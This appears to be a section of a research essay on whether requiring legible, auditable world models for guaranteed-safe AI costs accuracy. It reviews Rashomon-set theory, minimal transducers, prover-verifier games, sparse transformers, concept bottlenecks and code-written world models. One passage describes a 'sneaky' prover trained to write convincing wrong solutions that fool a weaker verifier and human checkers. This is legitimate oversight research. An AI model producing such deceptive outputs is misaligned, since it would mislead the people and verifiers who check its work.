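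The example also shows that one function can have both a readable and an unreadable form. If every function that a neural network can represent also had a readable form, requiring readability would add no approximation error. Barbiero (2026) makes a claim of this kind in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. He derives constraints on a model from a set of symmetries that he takes to define interpretability, and reports that language models built this way match equivalent opaque ones. He concludes that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design". *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) argues instead that interpretability fundamentally limits the range of patterns a model can express, and recommends the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the problem.

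The physics paper and Barbiero may disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "interpretable". The physics paper's clearest example is a formula that a physicist chose in advance, which restricts what the model can express. Barbiero's symmetries leave the model free to express anything. But satisfying them doesn't guarantee that an engineer can take out a model's heat-pump block and test it against a year of readings, so his result doesn't settle whether requiring legible structure makes world models less accurate.

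### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the idea that legible models must be less accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) responds to a 2001 paper in which the statistician Leo Breiman held that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. Rudin argues that for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes, very sparse models do about as well as complicated black boxes.

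Part of Rudin's answer is that Breiman compared black boxes with the wrong simple models. He seems to have had in mind linear models and the decision trees built by his own 1984 algorithm. In a linear model, the risk of reoffending, for example, must rise or fall steadily with age. The 1984 algorithm builds a tree one split at a time without checking whether the whole tree is the best available. Modern computers can search for the best small tree. They can also fit additive models in which each input has its own curve, so that risk can fall with age and then level off. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

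Her own experience came from New York City's power grid, where from 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs to get a probability. Because the power engineers could read the simple model, they could point out problems in the data, which led to more accurate predictions. Comparing two finished models on a fixed data set would not measure this gain, because it came from auditing the data.

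### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that accuracy and interpretability trade off when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Breiman noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data almost equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues mathematically that when there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

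Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. They define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose training error is within some margin *θ* of the best:

{ *f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + *θ* }.

If the best model is wrong on 20% of evenings and *θ* is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in this set.

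In the simplest illustration by Semenova and her co-authors, the simple class is a random sample from a complex class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough to give at least a 99% probability that the best simple model's training error will be close to the lowest true error in the complex class. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. They acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random, but they use the example because simple models are often spread fairly evenly among complex ones.

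Their more realistic theorem replaces the random sample with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and the loss must change smoothly enough that nearby models have similar errors. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of a certain size that fit inside it. A large Rashomon set fits many such balls, so it contains many accurate simple models.

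The interaction example fails the first of these conditions. The nearest additive model is still 2 megawatts off, no matter how many models with the interaction are in the Rashomon set. How well a simple model can approximate a complex one also depends heavily on the number of inputs. A model that divides a single input into steps can halve its guaranteed error by doubling the number of steps. With ten inputs and a fixed grid of cells, halving the guaranteed error takes 1,024 times as many cells. Simple models can approximate complex ones while staying small when there are few inputs, or when the problem splits into pieces with few inputs each. Legible structure is supposed to provide that split.

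The conditions are also hard to check. One of the theorems assumes that a simple model is among those with the lowest error on all future cases, which Semenova and her co-authors concede nobody can verify. As an indirect sign, they suggest comparing very different learning methods. If several perform about equally well on a data set, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. On all 52 public data sets they tried, accuracy first improved as they allowed more complex models and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. A developer could run the same test cheaply on household demand before paying anyone to write a legible model of it.

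### What noise does to the argument

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace the abundance of good models to randomness in the outcomes. This noise makes each model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so models that look good in training do worse on new data. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower decision trees. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will be accurate enough. They showed this last step on 19 data sets, and when they added noise to four real data sets, the tree depth that predicted best went down.

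The results are meant for tables of data about people in criminal justice, health care, lending and education. Whether someone reoffends within two years depends on things no table records, such as whether they find a job. Published estimates of the share of wrong or random labels in real data sets range from 8% to 38.5%.

Rudin accepts that the argument may not hold to the same extent without noise. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair, and neural networks perform best on problems like that. The theory of estimation error gives another reason why the argument may weaken. When a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. With 100,000 training cases, and ignoring constants, a flexible class that has a capacity of 1,000 and contains a nearly perfect model has an estimation error of about 0.01 at the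 fast rate. A restricted class that has a capacity of 100 but contains no such model has an estimation error of about 0.03 at the slow rate, so the restriction raises estimation error as well as approximation error.

Even when data about people are noisy, requiring interpretable rules can lead to worse decisions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares a system for deciding on donated kidneys with XGBoost, a widely used black-box method that combines many decision trees. The system settled 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules, and its average decision cost was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. There was essentially no increase in the cases where the rules were most certain. Most of it came from less certain cases that XGBoost also handled badly.

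For a power grid, this makes household behaviour a favourable case for legible structure, since the data are noisy and mostly in tables. Data on the wires aren't noisy, but physicists already have legible equations for them. The least favourable cases would be tasks with little noise and no known theory, such as judging a cable's condition from photographs.

Noise can also hide a loss of accuracy at individual substations that becomes large across a region. Suppose each substation's load varies randomly by about 10 megawatts from one evening to the next, and the legible model leaves out the 2-megawatt interaction. Its typical error rises only from 10 megawatts to 10.2, and 25 evenings of data are too few to detect the interaction reliably. Now add up the loads of 100 substations on a frosty evening with cheap electricity. If the random variations are independent, they largely cancel, and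 their sum is typically about 100 megawatts. But leaving out the interaction makes every substation's forecast 2 megawatts too low, which makes the regional forecast 200 megawatts too low.

Semenova, Chen and their co-authors also found that noise tends to make the good models disagree more about individual cases. So the noise that makes a simple model easier to find also makes it harder to know which one to believe. In guaranteed-safe AI, the world model's author could respond by including several of these models as a set and requiring the verifier to check every one, though this would widen the band.

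### The smallest world models can be unreadable

The results so far concern single predictions, but a world model also has to track a changing situation over many steps. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study how small such a model can be. Their work, funded partly by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, is about simulated worlds in which developers could test AI agents before release.

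An interface describes what an agent can observe. It gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions the agent might take, without describing what produces the outcomes. A transducer is a machine that can produce an interface. It has a set of memory states, and given its current state and an action, it draws an outcome and a next state according to fixed probabilities. Many different transducers can produce the same interface, so an agent could never tell which one it was in.

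In their example, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards and sees only the colour of the top one. It can move that card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. A transducer that records the full order of the cards needs 13! states, about 6.2 billion. Rosas and his co-authors point out that the robot only needs to count the red and black cards that have appeared since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² = 169 states. Strictly, this works only until the robot has gone through the deck once, because the colours then repeat in the same order. But even a model that records the order of the colours needs at most about 16,000 states.

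One systematic way to shrink a transducer is to merge equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they have the same probability of producing each outcome and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. Merging them changes nothing the agent could detect. It often helps human readers too, since they no longer have to follow distinctions that don't affect outcomes.

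Merging can't remove every redundancy, however. Each sequence of actions and outcomes has a list of *n* probabilities, one from each memory state. The canonical dimension is the largest number of these lists that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. If it is smaller than *n*, redundancy remains, because some state's predictions are a weighted combination of other states' predictions even though no two states are equivalent.

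For example, suppose a report each morning lists which of two power lines, A and B, are faulty. A controller then has time to test just one line, and by the next morning there is a new, unrelated set of faults. An ordinary model needs four states: neither, A only, B only, and both. None of them can be dropped, because each predicts a different pair of test results with certainty. But the canonical dimension is three, because the predictions for "both" follow from the others:

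both = (A only) + (B only) − (neither).

If the controller tests A, this gives a fault probability of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which is right, and testing B works the same way. So three states are enough if "neither" can have a probability of −1. Rosas and his co-authors call such numbers quasi-probabilities. They show that a model that allows them can always be reduced until its number of states equals its canonical dimension, and practical algorithms can do this. For ordinary probabilities, they know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest model.

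Nobody can run the three-state model as a simulation, because a computer can't draw a state with probability −1. An auditor also can't say what state the lines are supposed to be in. The final predictions are still proper probabilities, so a verifier could calculate with the model, but people couldn't check it part by part.

The four-state and three-state models make identical predictions, so legibility here takes more memory but reduces accuracy only if memory is limited. If the computer had room for just three states, a legible model might have to treat "both" as "A only". If all four reports were equally likely and the controller tested each line half the time, that model would get one test in eight wrong. Rosas and his co-authors assume that models reproduce the interface perfectly and leave approximate models to future work, so they don't say how large such losses would be in general.

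With 20 lines instead of two, the ordinary model needs 2²⁰ states, or about a million, while the model with quasi-probabilities needs 21. But an engineer would write the ordinary model as 20 yes-or-no variables, one for each line, and anyone could check them separately. The number of states a model has to distinguish can therefore be very different from how much a person has to read. Rosas and his co-authors mention this kind of compositional structure as a promising direction, and it may matter more for legible world models than the number of states.

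### Domains with no compact description

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, even with a legible model that is exactly right. People often cite it to support a broader objection, that some parts of the world are too complicated for any short description, so a legible model of them is bound to be inaccurate. That is a different problem, because a chaotic system can have a short and exact description. The rule "double the number and keep only the part after the decimal point" fits on one line, but any error in the starting value doubles at every step. If the starting value is known to ten decimal places, the forecast is worthless after about 33 steps, and a neural network with the same measurement does no better.

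Chaos magnifies differences between models. If errors double every day and the legible model starts with four times the error, its forecasts stay useful for two fewer days. Whether more complexity would recover those days is an empirical question, and atmospheric scientists have measured how accuracy changes with complexity in some of their models.

Incompressibility comes closer to supporting the objection. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by that much. If a system has 20 yes-or-no inputs and a coin toss has fixed the outcome for each of the roughly one million combinations, then almost certainly no description of the system is much shorter than the full table of outcomes.

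An opaque neural network also needs about a million bits of weights to store the table, and if it has seen only half of the rows, it will get about half of the others wrong. Dziugaite et al. state more generally that if a class of models can fit every possible set of labels on the training data, an algorithm that merely minimises training error can't be expected to learn anything from that data. So whenever a neural network predicts new cases well, the system must have some regularity, and the network's weights are a finite description of it.

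Data can have a short description that nobody is able to find. The output of a good encryption program looks random, although the program and its key may take up only a few pages. No known method of training a network on the output would recover the rule. Someone who has the program and key can predict every bit, so in this case the legible model is the only accurate one.

The remaining part of the objection is that some systems may have no accurate description short enough for people to read. A network with a billion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-gigabyte description. If a system's shortest accurate description is about that long, a computer can easily store it, but any model short enough for people to read must be less accurate. It is hard to show that a particular system is like this, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description of arbitrary data, and failing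 to find a shorter description does little to show that none exists.

A long model can still be auditable if people can check its parts separately. A telephone directory, for example, can hardly be compressed, but anyone can check an entry by dialling the number. The worst systems for guaranteed-safe AI would be those whose accurate descriptions are long and have parts that nobody can check without checking the rest. No theorem identifies which real systems are like this.

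## Training experiments that measure the price of legibility

When no theorem settles how much accuracy a model loses by having to be legible, researchers can train the same model twice, once with that requirement and once without. Comparing existing models can't isolate the requirement's effect, because they also differ in data, size and, as Rudin complained of Breiman's comparison, the effort that went into finding them. If the two training runs share their data and starting network, any accuracy gap larger than chance would produce comes from the requirement or from how the researchers imposed it.

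### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained language models to solve school arithmetic problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. A prover writes a worked solution, and a verifier scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover.

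The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect ones that the verifier rates highly. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
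2. The prover learns by trial and error, in both roles, to get higher scores from that verifier.
3. The round stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions join the verifier's examples, and both models go back to their original weights.

With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

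Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was valid. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People checked them more slowly and made more mistakes. When the prover trained with the game, people became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they checked the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had checked the original model's. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small verifier also made solutions easier for people to check.

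The sneaky solutions also fooled more people in later rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study that may have been flawed. GPT-4 could still find a clearly wrong step in these later solutions, which nobody can do with an obfuscated argument.

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracy on the arithmetic test at 60% and 80%, respectively. This gap is the legibility tax, and in 2024 it seemed to directly measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be legible.

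Kirchner and colleagues warned that their result might be too pessimistic, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested having one model find the answer and a second write it up. The helpful and sneaky provers also shared one set of weights, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

The verifier's size also affected the results. With a verifier ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen training settings caused these results, but if the pattern is real, an AI that writes world models should train against verifiers somewhat weaker than itself.

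### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tried the two-model arrangement by first training a solver only to get correct answers, then leaving it unchanged. A translator rewrote the solver's rough solutions for a verifier and was penalized if it changed the answer. It earned no extra reward for making a wrong solution more convincing. A sneaky translator, which saw the true answer, tried to write a convincing solution that ended with a wrong answer.

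Kim and Lee also changed the definition of a checkable prover. Kirchner and colleagues had required the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions and reject its wrong ones, so a prover that gets many problems wrong can still qualify. They prove that their game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the translator's solutions are checkable in this sense.

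| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

Translation cost about one problem out of 1,024. On the test set the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

The 22.3% is less reliable than the other figures because Kim and Lee had to rebuild the ordinary game with different models, prompts, learning algorithm and verifier training objective. They stopped that game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one, while their own method ran for eight. They measured a tax of 35 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original. The comparison between 57.0% and 56.9% doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same solver with and without translation.

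Kim and Lee say another main cause of the tax may have been that the prover in the ordinary game had no room to reason before it began writing its proof. If so, a single model with some private scratch space might avoid the tax without a translator. Under both explanations, the tax comes from how the researchers set up the training, and neither implies that correct answers in school arithmetic are hard to explain.

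It's less clear that the translations are legible. The experiment used small models (7 billion parameters for the solver and translator, 1.5 billion for the verifier), and no people tested the results. Kim and Lee observe only that the translations became shorter and more structured.

Their sample shows why that isn't enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The written steps don't show which answer is right, so a reader has to reread the question and do the last step herself. The missing step is easy to supply here, but leaving one out would be a serious omission in a proof that a substation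 won't overload.

### From one answer to a whole model

A grid operator might hope to do the same with a world model by training an opaque network to forecast as accurately as possible, then having another AI translate the network into blocks that engineers can check.

In arithmetic, the translator has to preserve only one number, which a simple program can check, but a translated world model has to agree with the network on every query the verifier might ask. A model with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible queries. If the operator tries 1,024 of them at random and finds no disagreement, she can be 95% confident only that the two models disagree on less than about 0.3% of queries. Getting that figure below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 queries, which still takes little compute.

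But random queries are the wrong test, because the verifier has to cover the worst case. A controller that searches for plans that pass the translated model will also tend to find plans that the model passes but should reject. For example, the network and its translation could agree on every ordinary evening but differ on a plan to charge 20,000 cars in a hard frost.

A translated world model also has to work without the original. In arithmetic, the translator only has to justify one answer that the solver has already found, but the translated grid model has to forecast tomorrow evening by itself, because the verifier reasons only about the translation. The translator must therefore find a legible model that is as accurate as the network, which is the problem the operator started with. If no such model exists, the approximation error remains however carefully the translator works.

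The opaque network can still supply training data for the legible model. Estimating every pairwise interaction in the earlier grid example took about 50,000 evenings of data. A network trained on many substations could label that many imaginary evenings in minutes. The legible model would reproduce the network's mistakes, but it would have enough examples.

Another option, closer to what Kim and Lee did, is to translate one forecast at a time, when the controller proposes a plan. However, nobody can check the answer until the next morning, and there may be no reasons to report for a forecast from a network trained on data from millions of households.

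### Networks with most of their connections removed

Developers can train a network to be easier to read instead of translating it afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

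Each neuron then connects to only a few others. Sparse connections also made the 200-part grid model practical to audit, but here training determines which connections to keep.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. In one task, it has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many neurons and channels as they could while keeping the model's error at a set level. They removed each part by freezing it at its average activity. They then counted the nonzero weights in what was left, called a circuit, and treated smaller circuits as more interpretable.

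The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, which confirms that the sparse model relied on it.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and a later component copies the kind to the end of the text. A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

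An audit of a world model should work this way, with someone finding a fault by reading the structure and then confirming it with a test. But each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and Gao and colleagues studied only three, which they picked because they looked simple.

Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. But widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both the predictions and the circuits. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by using a larger network.

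Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. A comparison of two models that predict equally well leaves out this difference. The comparison that matters for competitiveness gives both models the same computing budget, and the sparse model would then be much less accurate.

Sparse models are less efficient than dense ones partly because of the hardware. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on everything else, including scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but they don't expect even purpose-built chips to make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. They also haven't kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a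 survey of the field, says doing so is still a challenge. These limits rule out a sparse version of a leading language model. They may matter less for a substation forecast, which could need far fewer weights.

Other kinds of sparsity reduce accuracy less but also do less to make a model legible. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once in some layers, and reports that a moderately wider network can make up for extreme sparsity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a trained model's attention, the mechanism that passes information between words, sparser without making its predictions worse. The method leaves most of the rest of the network dense, and the paper warns against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of what a model does.

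None of these methods assigns meanings to a model's parts before training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, but someone still has to work out each explanation after training.

### Predictions that must pass through named concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It first predicts concepts that people named before training, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and then predicts the answer, such as the species of bird, from those concepts alone. A person can read the predicted concepts, correct one that looks wrong and see whether the answer changes.

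Concept bottleneck models were often less accurate than unrestricted ones. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy of adding unnamed neurons that carry extra information past the concepts. This narrows the gap, but part of the prediction then depends on information a person can't read. The paper instead keeps the strict bottleneck and trains its final step to imitate an opaque model. *AnyBottle* (2026) also learns from an opaque model and reports matching that model's accuracy on six image datasets, using far fewer concepts than rival methods and no human concept labels.

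Taken at face value, these results mean that requiring legible structure now barely reduces accuracy, at least in image classification. This conclusion depends on whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, checked this on the standard test for these models, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They first trained classifiers only on the concepts that people had marked as present in each photograph. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70%, so something other than the marked concepts must be contributing to their accuracy.

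| Information given to the classifier | Species accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concepts that people marked in each photograph | 37.5% |
| Concept scores from a network that sees the whole photograph | 72% |
| Concept scores that each depend on one small patch | 43% |

Most of the extra accuracy disappeared when each score could depend on only a small patch of the picture. The scores computed from whole photographs had apparently contained information about the species beyond the concepts they were named for. The usual training labels encourage this because every photograph of a species gets the same list of concepts, even if the bird's legs are hidden. A model can therefore get every concept right just by recognising the species.

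Restricting the scores to patches didn't solve the problem, because scores for the body, wings and tail often responded to the bird's head. In another popular design, scores barely changed when the researchers covered the part of the bird the concept described.

These models fail the local check in the same way as the jointly tuned heat-pump and car blocks. If an expert looks at the beak and corrects the "curved beak" score, her correction may make the answer worse, because the next stage of the model has learned to use that score as a clue to the species as a whole.

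The drop from 72% to 43% is an imprecise measure of the accuracy lost by requiring legibility, because a single paid worker marked the concepts in each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no marks leave out gradations that the photograph shows. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference point rather than a ceiling. They also accept that some leakage of this kind can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. The list is likely to be incomplete in a model of a power grid, whose author may include blocks for heat pumps and cars but none for a televised cup final.

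The choice of opaque baseline also matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) builds its baseline from a concept model with 500 extra unnamed neurons and switches off the training signal for the concepts. This baseline has as much capacity as the models it is compared with, so a gap in accuracy can't come from size. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the accuracy of a concept model trained only on the final answer, between 86.6% and 91.9%, as the highest possible. Those scores aren't a strict upper limit, because a restriction can improve accuracy when data are scarce.

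### Concepts in language models

The largest experiment of this kind comes from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained two types of language model with and without a layer of concepts, using the same text and varying the computing power about a thousandfold. They built a library of over 33,000 concepts by automatically tagging millions of documents, which makes it closer to AI-written structure than a list of bird parts is. They report that the concept layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as scale increases.

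The trend is encouraging, but the fitted curves can't show what happens at much larger scales. For one type of model, the fit implies that with unlimited resources the prediction error would fall to 1.86 without concepts and to 1.19 with them. Restricting how a model represents text shouldn't lower the lowest error it can reach, so the difference is probably an artifact of the fitting. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, and the smallest concept models were at an unusual disadvantage because the concept layer took up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter network, compared with 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one.

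The 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But Madsen and colleagues didn't train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, so the comparison at that size is again between models that differ in many ways.

Steerling-8B is also a hybrid model. Besides the named concepts, it has concepts it discovers itself and a remainder that belongs to no concept. Named and discovered concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to its predictions. For a safety audit, the important figure would be the model's accuracy with the named concepts alone.

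### Distance from a world model

These experiments show that the accuracy gap between two training runs can shrink a great deal when someone finds a better method, as the legibility tax did. A measured gap is therefore closer to an upper limit on the accuracy lost to legibility than to an estimate of it, provided the legible model really is legible. This condition needs the most careful checking when there is no gap, because a model can match its opaque counterpart if parts with harmless names carry hidden information.

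Their tasks also leave out much of what makes a world model difficult to build. The arithmetic problems and bird photographs have fixed answers that no action by the model changes. A grid model has to predict what will happen if a controller takes an action it has never taken before. An error in one hour's forecast also affects the next hour's, since a car that didn't charge at six still needs charging at seven.

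A closer test would use a real grid. Developers could train two forecasters on the same records with the same amount of compute. One could use any internal structure, while the other would have to predict separate meter readings for heat pumps, cars and batteries, and add them up through stated connections. The developers would compare the two forecasters on ordinary evenings, new tariffs and severe frosts. They would then plant faults in individual blocks of the legible forecaster and see whether engineers could find them.

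## World models written as code compared with neural world models

Language models already write small world models as computer programs, mostly for games. These programs are closer to what guaranteed-safe AI needs than arithmetic solutions or bird classifiers are, because they predict what an action will do and use each prediction as the starting point for the next. Researchers have measured the programs' accuracy and how well a planner performs with them, but have seldom compared them with a neural world model trained on the same data.

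### How a language model writes a world model

A language model can serve as a world model itself, by predicting what happens next whenever someone asks. Here it instead writes a program that makes the predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the finished program then runs without any further calls to the language model. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. An agent acts in the environment, often at random, and records each situation, the action it took and what happened next.
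2. The language model reads some of these records, and sometimes a description of the rules, and writes a program that takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation.
3. A test script runs the program on the records and compares its output with what really happened.
4. The script sends failed cases and error messages back to the language model, which revises the program.
5. The loop stops when the program passes every test or the budget runs out. A planner then uses the program to try out actions before the agent takes them.

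Suppose a substation's load was 82 megawatts at six o'clock, a controller delayed charging for 500 cars, and the load at seven was 78.5 megawatts. If the program predicted 82 for seven o'clock, the language model might trace the 3.5-megawatt error to the 500 cars, which would have drawn 7 kilowatts each, and add the missing rule.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) tested world models written as code on task planning and gridworlds, which are simple games played on a grid. The agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, and it could adapt to a new environment by editing its code. The program also had to be optimistic, meaning that it had to fit the records and still let the planner find a reward. This encourages an agent to explore a game, but a verifier needs a model that isn't biased towards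 good outcomes.

### Hundreds of small programs

WorldCoder writes a single program for everything, which becomes very hard in more complicated environments. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have the language model write hundreds of small programs instead. Each makes one claim, for example that a player who moves left on a platform has a horizontal velocity of −2. The system turns each claim into a probability distribution that favours the stated value but leaves some probability for the others. A program has no opinion when its condition doesn't apply. The full model multiplies the distributions together:

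*p*(next) ∝ ∏ *pᵢ*(next)^*θᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the distribution from program *i*, and *θᵢ* is a weight that the system fits to the recorded data. The system deletes programs whose weight falls below 0.01, which removes many of the language model's bad guesses. Writing a world model took about eight hours and up to $20 of calls to GPT-4o.

The tests used two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs and jumps through a room to reach a key. The system saw less than a minute of play from each game, then could take up to 3,000 steps itself. The tests also included a rearranged version of each game, for which the system got no new demonstration. Pong had three balls and three opponents, and Montezuma's Revenge had more enemies and ladders. The neural baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

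| Method | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma | Montezuma, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | +17.0 | +1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so PoE-World still lost badly. With little data, it did better than the neural network, which needed over a million steps to overtake it in Pong and then won easily. The theory of estimation error would predict this, since structure helps most when data are scarce.

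But PPO learns which moves to make and doesn't predict what will happen, so these scores can't measure the accuracy cost. The Montezuma result is also partly due to the planner, which searched for ways to reach goal objects such as the key, whereas PPO had to come across the key by chance before it could learn from it.

On 1,000 random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. For single attributes of moving objects, PoE-World was correct 76% of the time and WorldCoder 58%. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not run a neural world model on this test, but they mention that one such model, Diamond, sometimes generates a player walking through a wall even after training on almost 100 hours of observations.

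Even with the better model, the planner reached the key in only five of nine attempts in the original game and four of nine in the rearranged version. The scores of 100 are possible because each model got several planning runs. PoE-World also learns hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are inside a conveyor belt. Without these constraints, the planner succeeded in two of nine attempts in each version, although prediction accuracy was almost the same (30% instead of 31% in the original game).

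### Board and card games

Games with written rules should suit this method best. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and records of five plays of each. They had invented four of the games, so code for those could not have been in the model's training data. They then tested the programs the model wrote on 10,000 moves from other plays. The last column of the table shows how often a second program, which guesses the hidden cards or moves, made a guess consistent with what the player had seen.

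| Game | Moves predicted correctly | Calls to the language model | Hidden information consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect four | 100% | 2 | none hidden |
| Generalized chess (new) | 100% | 5 | none hidden |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 17 | none hidden |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 4 | 100% |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 144 | 93.6% |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 500 | 53.8% |

The language model used its whole budget of 500 calls without writing a correct world model of gin rummy, even though the card game has a complete rule book. Lehrach and colleagues think it failed because the game's scoring has several stages that depend on one another.

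The records in this test revealed the hidden information afterwards. Without it, the last figure fell from 53.8% to 9.5% for gin rummy, and from 100% to 67% for a bargaining game. A grid operator would often face this harder case, because a substation meter shows the total load but not how much of it comes from heat pumps.

In backgammon, the program was right about 99.9% of moves, but a planner using it won only 7 or 8% of games against the same kind of planner with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good in all the games without hidden information, which doesn't match their table of results. They don't explain the losses, but the program's few errors may come up in positions that decide games.

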